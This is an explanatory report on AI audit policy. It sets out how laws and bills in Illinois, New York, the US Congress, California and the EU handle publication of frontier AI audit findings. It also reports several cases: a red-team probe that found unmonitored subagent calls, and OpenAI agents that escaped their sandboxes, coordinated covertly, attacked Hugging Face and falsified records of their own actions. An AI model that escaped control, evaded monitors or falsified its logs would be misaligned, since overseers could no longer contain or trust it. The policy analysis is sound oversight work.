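# Mandatory publication of frontier AI audit findings when developers oppose it

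## What is a frontier AI audit finding, and who reads it today?

A frontier AI audit is an independent check on a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that builds the most capable AI models. The auditor compares the company's practices or claims with a stated standard, using information the public cannot see, such as internal records, staff interviews and unreleased models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with a very large amount of computation; the US laws on the subject set the threshold at 10^26 operations. An audit finding is a conclusion the auditor reaches, for instance that the company departed from its own safety procedures.

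Outside checks on these companies have mostly been voluntary, but that is starting to change. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites an Illinois statute, SB 315, that requires large frontier developers to hire a third party for an independent audit every year. No report is due under the statute before 2028, and the company that hires the auditor may not want anyone else to read the result. Until the Illinois reports arrive, evidence on whether mandatory publication works has to come from other fields, where governments and companies have had to publish unwelcome findings about themselves. AI so far has only a short record of voluntary checks, which is most useful for seeing where findings go unpublished.

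### Evaluation, compliance and adequacy

People use the word "audit" loosely, and it helps to separate three jobs.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when users seemed to be AI-lab employees, though the effects were small on average. This finding is about models, so nobody could infer from it whether a company had kept a promise, but it ought to worry an auditor who plans to test models while working inside the lab.

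A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own frontier AI framework, the written procedures by which it undertakes to assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Almost no clear examples have been published. The closest comes from METR, an independent research organisation that tests AI models and their safeguards. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the company's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. Among other things, he found a bug that left calls by subagents (helper agents launched by other agents) unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours, as Charnock and colleagues recount. METR was testing the monitoring system, not compliance with a framework, but if Anthropic had committed in its framework to monitoring all agent activity, the same bug would have been a compliance finding.

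An assessment of adequacy is a judgment of whether the framework would keep risk low if the company followed it exactly. METR has come close to making one too. In October 2026 the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized METR as questioning the methodology of an Anthropic risk report but affirming that the risk was low. A finding like that concerns the quality of the company's reasoning, and a company can receive one without having broken any rule.

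The distinction matters because the developer writes the framework. A company with a vague or undemanding framework can easily pass a compliance audit, while a safer company can fail because it promised more. The Illinois audit checks compliance with the statute's requirements, so publishing its findings in full would not give readers an independent view of whether the developer's promises were good enough, unless the auditor also assessed that.

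### Where findings go missing

Before the public can read a finding, the developer has to choose an auditor, grant access, comment on a draft and allow the report to be published. A finding can be kept from the public at any of these steps.

Choosing the auditor is the earliest way a developer can influence findings and the hardest to detect, because a report does not show what a lenient auditor failed to find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators as dependent on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Charnock and colleagues add that a developer that decides case by case whether to have a review at all may be readier to commission one when it expects good news. Anthropic has acknowledged the risk, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the company's proposal for a system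 that would rate evaluators and assign them to developers, so that developers cannot shop for the most lenient.

Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators get the same access as ordinary users, sending the model inputs and reading its outputs. METR says a thorough investigation of misbehaving agents would need more, including running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors primarily need access to people.

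The auditors then write a draft. Developers have a fair claim to see it, because auditors make factual errors and may include details that would help an attacker. But reviewing the draft also gives developers a chance to pressure auditors over which findings to include. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a near miss that a developer wants left out because it caused no harm, even though it exposed an important weakness. Auditors may also soften their criticism without being asked. Chiodo worries that those who work in the company's offices go to the Friday drinks, make friends and find criticism harder to write.

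The last stage is publication, when the developer may redact passages or, under some contracts, block the findings entirely. Redaction does the least damage when readers can see where it occurred. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of 2026 drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and all four let METR publish without their approval. Those are about the best voluntary terms so far. Even so, Charnock and colleagues point out, METR noted that some supporting context had been removed without each omission being marked.

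### What developers publish voluntarily

Audit findings appear mainly in the system card, a document that a developer issues with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. Some results from outside evaluators appear there, and others appear in reports that the evaluators publish themselves.

Brundage and colleagues surveyed this practice as of December 2025 and called public reporting "sparse and inconsistent". System cards sometimes mention outside evaluators only in the abstract, or rely on them without naming them, so readers don't know whom to ask. Details of method are often missing. The contracts are bespoke and confidential, so outsiders can seldom learn what the evaluator agreed not to publish. The assessments cover a system at one point in time, but companies keep updating their systems without inviting the evaluators back.

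A more recent and narrower study, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), found similar gaps. It checked whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind report five indicators of how well outsiders could monitor a model's written reasoning. No company reports all five, but each is reported by at least one, so none is impossible to report. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has conceded of his company's long model cards and risk reports that "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

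Few people usually read the fullest version of a finding. In METR's assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI, the relevant company staff received the private findings before publication. Brundage and colleagues propose also giving the unredacted report to boards and executives and, in some cases, regulators, with a summary or redacted version for everyone else. Contracts determine how much everyone else sees, and Charnock and colleagues lay out the possible terms for what they call embedded assessments, in which evaluators have access much like an employee's and typically work in the developer's offices.

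Under the most secretive arrangement, the public does not learn that a review took place. Under a slightly more open one, the evaluator discloses the developer's name and the review's purpose and dates, but not the findings. A summary report adds the main findings, the evaluators' access, the limits of their work and their recommendations. A detailed report also gives the methods and evidence, so that readers can judge the conclusions for themselves.

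Either kind of report can come with an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of the findings, though the purpose and dates of the engagement still become public. Under a contract for a detailed report, a developer could therefore allow favourable findings to be published in full but reduce unfavourable ones to a bare statement. The argument for exit clauses is that they make developers more willing to take part, which matters while participation is voluntary because a developer that dislikes the terms can decline the review. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless favour guarantees that developers cannot block findings. They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, narrow redaction rights, and a statement by the evaluator on whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

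### The Hugging Face investigation

The most substantial outside findings so far concern an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, when some of the agents escaped their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to analyse what the agents had done. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their 91-page joint analysis came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account.

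METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood Research also published, reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents successfully falsified parts of the record of their own actions.

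OpenAI controlled the scope of the investigation, including the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators focused mostly on the last week of that period. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's handling of its inquiry, and its plans for repair. It also excluded checking the claims in OpenAI's report, which METR did not see before publication. Readers therefore got an independent account of the agents' behaviour, but had to rely largely on OpenAI for information about the company's conduct.

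OpenAI also controlled the release. It agreed at the outset that METR and Redwood could describe the general scope and terms of the engagement, but it could redact any other non-public information. METR states on the front page that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. The private report to OpenAI contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, limited the public version to thirty, with paraphrases for some of the rest.

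OpenAI also gave feedback beyond its redactions, and the investigators responded by making corrections and changing the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR disclosed in a footnote that it had been conscious of the risk of discouraging developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this had influenced judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell how much milder the report became.

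The arrangement still had strengths. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models that it valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and extended the planned site visit from two days to six. It added the last two days because the investigators had written in a draft that their data were incomplete. Recording the limits of their access in a document that may become public seems to help investigators get more access.

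The case is weaker evidence than it seems that developers will publish bad findings, because OpenAI had already described the secret message board at a security conference on 5 August and many other details were public. Suppressing the outside report would have drawn attention without hiding the central facts. The case offers little guidance on whether a developer would publish a weakness that nobody outside the company suspects.

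### Amodei's redaction rule

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he argued for slowing the improvement of AI capabilities and committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators whatever its competitors did. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks in the offices, badges, company computers, direct access to employees, and permissions comparable to those of the internal teams that assess risk. They could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control.

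According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged and commercially sensitive information, as well as material that third parties had supplied in confidence. It could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable. This right is much narrower than OpenAI's power over the Hugging Face report, which extended to anything non-public.

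Many findings will be both unfavourable and sensitive. Before Anthropic fixed its subagent bug, a published description would have told attackers which activity was unmonitored, so the company had a good reason to withhold the same passage that embarrassed it. Commercial sensitivity is an even vaguer ground for withholding, so much depends on who decides. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that she expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Chiodo went further, saying that a proposal which reserves a right to withhold anything has already failed on safety. That seems too strong, because some details of security systems clearly should stay private. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluator state whether a redaction matters, which would at least warn readers that something important is missing,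 even though they could not read it.

Amodei compared his evaluators to the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic's evaluators would also have desks at the company, but they would be there by invitation rather than by law, as bank supervisors are.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon matched the pledge on access, promising independent evaluators employee-level access to his company's systems. Elon Musk of xAI replied that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that neither response endorsed all of Amodei's plan, and that Altman's promise concerns what evaluators may see rather than what they may publish. Chief executives made these commitments in public statements and can revise them the same way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), dated November, Amodei set out principles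 for AI legislation alongside the steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

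## What do current laws and bills require developers to publish?

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315) is the only enacted law discussed here that requires developers to publish an outside auditor's report. Legislators in New York and Congress have proposed similar requirements, and each proposal would close some of the gaps in the Illinois law. California and the European Union require developers to disclose how they handle risk, but the public mostly sees the developer's own account.

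### The Illinois act

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its main duties start on 1 January 2028. From then, a large frontier developer (one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year) must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework explaining how it deals with catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

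From the same date, the developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's whole section on frameworks. A company that crosses the revenue threshold after that date has 90 days before the duty begins. The auditor has to check more than whether the developer followed its own framework, because the section also requires the developer to publish a transparency report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use of its models, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and redact only what the law allows.

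In Illinois, the developer chooses the auditor. The state does not license auditors, but they must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but may not tie the payment to the result.

The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The text does not mention interviews with staff, which Chiodo considers the most important kind of access. An auditor who wants interviews may have to negotiate for them. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and impose confidentiality terms.

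The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied. If there were material deviations, the auditor must describe them, explain why they occurred and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. It must name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, describe their methods and the nature of the information they reviewed, and be signed by the lead auditor.

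The words "substantially" and "material" give the auditor some discretion. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to monitor all its internal AI agents, and the auditor finds that it missed some. The auditor might reasonably leave out a lapse that lasted an afternoon, but should report one that lasted months. The audit does not cover whether the framework is adequate, because the act lists the topics a framework must cover without specifying how strict the promises must be. The closest the auditor has to come to judging their quality is assessing internal controls.

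The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a high-level summary of the findings and a copy of the report with "appropriate redactions". It must also send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency. This is a large improvement on a voluntary contract with an exit clause. The developer still writes the summary and could describe bad findings in the mildest terms. But readers can compare the summary with the redacted report, and the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

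A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the removed text for five years. The permitted grounds do not include embarrassment, legal privilege or commercial sensitivity, although Amodei's redaction rule for Anthropic includes the last two. The drafters probably left out commercial sensitivity on purpose, because a few paragraphs earlier they let developers impose security measures to protect both "confidential business information" and trade secrets, and of the two, the redaction clause mentions only trade secrets.

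A developer that does not commission the audit, or does not publish a compliant report, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The same limits apply to a developer that fails to follow its own framework, so a report of months of missed monitoring would give the attorney general evidence for a second penalty. That is another reason for a developer to want the passage out of the public version. (Whether sums of this size deter anyone is a question for the comparison of enforcement designs.)

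### How a developer could still hide a finding in Illinois

The Illinois act gives the state no right to see what the developer removes. The attorney general and the agency may ask for the auditor's report, but the developer can send it with the same redactions as the public version. In the monitoring example, the developer could black out the passage in both versions and cite cybersecurity. That would be proper if the passage described a live weakness, but probably not if the company had fixed the weakness months before, and officials could not tell which was true from the redacted page. The act also assigns no official to review redactions.

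The act exempts from public records requests any unredacted audit report held by the attorney general or the agency, but it sets out no procedure for demanding one. The state might still obtain a copy in a lawsuit or from a developer that volunteers it.

An employee could also expose an improper redaction. The act protects staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general and have reasonable cause to believe it happened. But the employee would need to be one of these staff, have access to both the redacted and unredacted versions of the audit report, and have the courage to report the violation.

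The next year's auditor may be a more dependable check on redactions. The annual audit covers the whole section, including the redaction clause, and the auditor is entitled to unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. On a natural reading, the second auditor could compare the public and complete versions of the first report and list an unjustified redaction as a deviation. This is not explicit in the act, however, and the correction would come a year late from an auditor the developer also chose.

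Another weakness is that the act sets no date by which the auditor must deliver the report, and the 30 days begin only when the developer receives it. The developer must hire an auditor annually and can face a penalty for failing to have the audit done, but it is unclear how late an audit must be to count as not done. The act also doesn't regulate drafts, so a developer that gets one for comment could dispute it for months, sometimes with good reason, before the auditor issues the final report and the 30 days begin. The first reports could come out in 2028, but a company that hired its auditor late that year might publish nothing until 2029 without clearly breaking the law.

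### New York's bill: more for officials, less for the public

New York legislators have proposed a different arrangement in two identical bills, S10373 in the New York State Senate (2026) and A11636 in the New York State Assembly (2026). The bills would amend the RAISE Act, the state's existing law on frontier models, which has no audit requirement. Senator Gounardes introduced the Senate bill in May, and the Assembly's rules committee introduced the Assembly bill in July at the request of Assembly member Wright. Each went to its chamber's technology committee. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them if they don't pass before the legislature's two-year term ends at the close of 2026.

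Under the New York bill, the third-party verifier would publish a summary of its findings within 60 days of completing its report, and the developer would then have 15 days to link to it from its website. The developer would still choose and pay the verifier, but it would no longer write the summary that most people read.

The verifier would also look for more than an Illinois auditor must. It would report every departure from the developer's framework, including immaterial ones, and say where the framework needs more detail before anyone can properly check compliance. Identifying those gaps would help with vague frameworks, a problem Illinois does not address. The verifier would also compare its findings with the developer's statements to the public and the government about catastrophic risk, and report any inconsistencies.

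The verifier would also decide whether the developer had lawfully redacted the documents that the developer itself publishes under the RAISE Act, such as its framework. It would not rule on redactions to its own report, because the bill does not require anyone to publish that report.

Officials would learn much more than in Illinois. The developer would have to keep the report for at least five years and let the attorney general or the state office that administers the law inspect an unredacted version on request. In the monitoring example, an official could see which agents the company had missed and for how long, then decide whether the public summary was fair.

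Under the New York bill, the public would get only a summary, and the full report would be exempt from public records requests. The summary could not include anything that would jeopardise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The state office would have until July 2028 to write rules on what summaries must contain and may omit, so they could turn out brief or long. If the rules required little, outside experts could not judge whether the verifier had been thorough enough. Illinois readers, by contrast, should at least see the auditor's methods and reasoning, with omissions marked and explained.

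The penalties match those in Illinois, $1 million and then $3 million, but they apply to developers. The bill names no fine for a verifier that publishes late or not at all. Before 2029, developers could hire any verifier as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. From 2029, they could hire only verifiers accredited by the state office. The office could revoke accreditation, which would give it some leverage over a verifier that didn't publish. It could also temporarily bar people who leave a verifier from working for a frontier developer. The bill doesn't solve the timing problem, because the 60 days run from the report's completion and it sets no deadline for the verifier to complete the report.

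### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the U.S. House in July, contains the most detailed scheme. It could also affect compliance in Illinois, because the Illinois act lets a developer comply with a federal law instead if the state agency designates that law's audit requirements as substantially equivalent or stricter.

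The bill would create two tiers of developer. A large frontier developer, counted together with its affiliates, would have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A very large one would have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent more than $10 billion on AI development over the same period. Very large developers would have to meet the duties of both tiers.

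In the lower tier, each developer would commission an annual compliance audit on terms taken almost word for word from Illinois. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor would have a right of access to personnel, systems and documents. A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks.

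A developer that redacted a publication in this tier would also have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Another clause would let the Under Secretary and the US attorney general request the audit report, but in redacted form. The two clauses are hard to reconcile. If the duty to send an unredacted copy prevails, only the attorney general would be limited to the redacted version.

The bill adds a ground for redaction that Illinois lacks, the protection of a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". An audit of this kind largely examines whether such mechanisms work. For example, if a system for monitoring internal agents failed, a developer could cite this ground to remove almost any passage about how it failed. A company that wanted to hide a finding would probably try this ground first.

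#### Licensed verifiers for the largest companies

A very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would have to go beyond checking compliance and judge whether the developer's risk mitigation is adequate, which neither Illinois nor New York requires. Under the bill, mitigation is adequate if it is good enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a strange test for an auditor, because a model with enormous anticipated benefits could pass while remaining quite dangerous.

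The verifier would report at least every six months, so a developer could not postpone the findings indefinitely. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the government would have the complete text before the developer began deciding what to redact for the public. The bill does not stop a verifier from showing the developer a draft, so the developer could still press for changes before the report is sent. But the verifier would have to describe any limits on its access, and its lead assessor would have to certify that the report left out nothing material.

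The licensing rules give the verifier its own reason not to soften findings to please its client. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it could show that it had identified the problem in a report and recommended adequate fixes, and that the developer had failed to make them.

After each report, the developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it was doing about the recommendations, and the verifier would have seven more days to say whether that was enough. Both the summary of findings and the verifier's opinion would go to the Under Secretary within 30 days of the original report. Within the same 30 days, the developer would publish its own summary and the redacted report. It could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect the interests the bill lists, which for this tier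 include personal privacy, and it would have to describe and justify its redactions.

If a redaction looked too broad, the US attorney general or a state attorney general who had opted into the scheme could ask the Under Secretary to review it. The Under Secretary could also start a review without a request. The review would take up to 30 days and could include a private reading of the complete report. Journalists, researchers and the verifier could not start a review, although the verifier could refer a violation to the attorney general. The procedure covers only the verifiers' reports, not annual compliance audits.

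The bill does not specify what happens when the Under Secretary finds a redaction unjustified, but the enforcement clause probably applies. Under that clause, a very large developer that failed to publish a properly redacted report would face up to $1 million per violation. Each day would count as a separate violation, so publishing a month late could cost as much as $30 million. The attorney general could also seek an injunction, a court order to comply. Daily penalties and injunctions would apply to the lower tier as well. In Illinois, the same delay would cost at most $1 million for a first violation, and the act does not mention injunctions. Its only daily fine is $1,000, for a company that fails to register with the state or to correct false information in its registration.

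In the upper tier, the duty to publish would cover only verifiers' regular reports, not their supplemental ones. A verifier would have seven days to send the Under Secretary and the developer a supplemental report if it decided that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, or that the fixes it had recommended would no longer be enough. Officials would therefore learn quickly that a company's safeguards had stopped working, but the public might hear nothing until the next regular report, which could be six months away, plus 30 days for publication. Some delay is sensible if the weakness can still be exploited, but the bill sets no date for publishing the supplemental report after the repair. It also exempts verifiers' reports held by the Under Secretary from federal freedom-of-information requests.

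#### Where the federal bill stands

Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought the bill could be part of a package ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

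The November elections changed the bill's prospects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and that Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, was reworking it and might go ahead without Obernolte. Under her version, developers that use AI to build its own successors with few people involved, a process called recursive self-improvement, would have to disclose that work and have it audited.

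Trahan released an outline of her version on 19 November but had not released the full text by the end of the month. The original bill would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in several areas, including third-party audits; her version would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the current one ends in early January 2027, so she will almost certainly have to introduce hers in the next Congress. The redaction review and the daily penalties could change before then.

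### California, the European Union and the White House

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require audits. Legislators considered annual audits from 2030 but dropped them before passing the bill. A large developer must publish its framework and, with each new frontier model, a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer can therefore report that an outside evaluator took part without publishing what the evaluator concluded. The grounds for redaction are the same as in Illinois, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

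Two other California proposals dealt with AI auditors and certifiers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same year, would have created a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. As introduced, neither bill would have required developers to publish an auditor's report.

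The European Union distinguishes between what developers report to the regulator and what they publish. Its AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A model is presumed to be covered if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. A company that signs the code's safety chapter gives its framework and a detailed report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. This report includes any available reports by external evaluators, so an unfavourable evaluation should reach the regulator.

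The company publishes only summaries of its framework and model report, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models. It may remove material to keep its safeguards effective or to protect sensitive commercial information, a looser category than trade secrets.

The EU's fines could be far larger than those in any American state. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. But the fines are for breaking the AI Act, which does not itself require a public summary of the safety report. The threat of a large fine therefore gives providers much more reason to be candid with the AI Office than with the public.

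In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as largely a set of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord left open the possibility of later regulation. Because it is voluntary, a signatory that withheld an external auditor's findings would not be breaking any law.

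### The terms side by side

The table leaves out the accord, which is not binding, and the two California proposals about certifiers and auditors. "Full text" means the version before the developer removes anything.

| Instrument | Who publishes | Deadline | Grounds for redaction | Who reviews redactions | Who sees the full text | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act (law; audits from 2028) | Developer: summary and redacted audit report | 30 days after receiving the report | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | No official named | Developer and auditor | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
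| New York S10373/A11636 (bill) | Verifier: summary only | 60 days after completing the report | Summary must omit anything that would jeopardise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Verifier checks the developer's own documents; state office writes rules for summaries | Developer and verifier; state office and attorney general on request | $1 million, then $3 million |
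| FRONTIER Act, large developers (bill) | Developer: summary and redacted audit report | 30 days after receiving the report | As in Illinois, plus risk-prevention mechanisms | No dispute procedure | Developer and auditor; apparently the Under Secretary | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (bill) | Developer: summary and redacted verifier's report | 30 days after receiving the report, which is due at least every six months | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security, privacy | Under Secretary, at an official's request | Developer, verifier and Under Secretary; US attorney general on request | $1 million per violation per day |
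| California SB 53 (law) | Developer: its own framework and transparency reports, with no audit | For transparency reports, no later than a new model's release | As in Illinois | No official named | Developer | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (law, with a voluntary code) | Developer: summarised framework and model report, where necessary | None fixed for the public version | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information | No separate procedure | Developer and AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of the AI Act |

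## How have developers responded to disclosure requirements?

The companies and trade groups that lobbied on these laws argued mostly about whether developers should have to hire auditors, and said little about whether the auditors' findings should be published. Trade associations have repeatedly opposed state audit mandates, though some developers have changed their minds. OpenAI opposed a California bill with an audit clause in 2024, but in 2026 it and Anthropic supported the Illinois act, which includes a duty to publish.

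### California drops its audit clause

In 2024 the California legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. From 2026, the bill would have required developers of the largest models to hire an auditor every year, publish a redacted copy of the report and show the attorney general the full version on request. This would have let state officials check the redactions, which officials in Illinois have no right to do.

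According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, 165 companies and organisations registered opposition to the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener accepted several that August, as ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reported, but he kept the audit clause. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* quotes his complaint that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He was objecting to the bill's scope, so the veto is weak evidence about audits.

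Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which is now California law. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that an Assembly committee added a third-party audit requirement in July over the industry's objections. Developers would have had until 2030 to comply, but legislators removed the requirement in September, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

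Nobody has admitted asking for the deletion. Wiener's staff told the San Francisco Public Press that they could not answer questions about who had made individual edits. They said that Anthropic had given technical assistance and that Wiener had talked with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies.

The late amendments also reduced what the public would see. An earlier version would have made developers publish regular risk assessments of models they use only internally. Wiener told a committee on 11 September that developers would now send these confidentially to the state's emergency office, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). This change affects publication more directly than the loss of the audit clause, because developers would still give the assessments to officials but no longer have to make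 them public.

At the same hearing, Anthropic supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and three tech trade groups, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The audit clause had already been removed, so it can't have been their only objection. When a committee member asked why the large platforms weren't taking a position, Wiener said he couldn't speak for them. OpenAI had written to Newsom asking the state to treat any company that complies with federal or international frameworks as complying with its own rules. Google took no public position.

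### New York drops one too

New York's RAISE Act also lost an audit clause, but accounts differ on when. The law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 included the audit and publication of a redacted report, according to two law firms' summaries, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Cooley adds that the March 2026 amendments removed the clause. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* says the clause was removed before the bill reached Hochul.

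The RAISE Act's audit mandate was probably removed before December 2025, when Hochul proposed replacing the bill with text taken from SB 53. In *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, Lapowsky listed the main provisions that would disappear, including a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and fines of up to $30 million. Audits aren't on the list, and an audit mandate would have been an odd omission if the bill still had one.

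The audit clause had attracted organised opposition. *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, singled out the annual audits as a barrier to new companies. The American Innovators Network, a startup group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in the state that year. But Lapowsky's sources said that Governor Hochul's rewrite went beyond what the state's tech lobby, Tech:NYC, had been seeking. Industry pressure probably mattered, but it doesn't fully explain the governor's actions.

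### Illinois keeps its clause

Most of the same trade groups opposed SB 315 in Illinois, but this time OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favour (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). Both had also hired lobbyists in the state capital and taken part in private negotiations, according to Moore (2026, *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*).

Legislators kept the audit clause but specified who could act as an auditor and what the audit should include, added protections for proprietary information, and moved the effective deadline from 2027 to 2028. Schweikert attributes these amendments to requests and recommendations from Anthropic, the state emergency management agency, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a nonprofit that favours regulation, but does not say who asked for what. Some of the amendments addressed the Senate Republican leader's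 complaint that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor.

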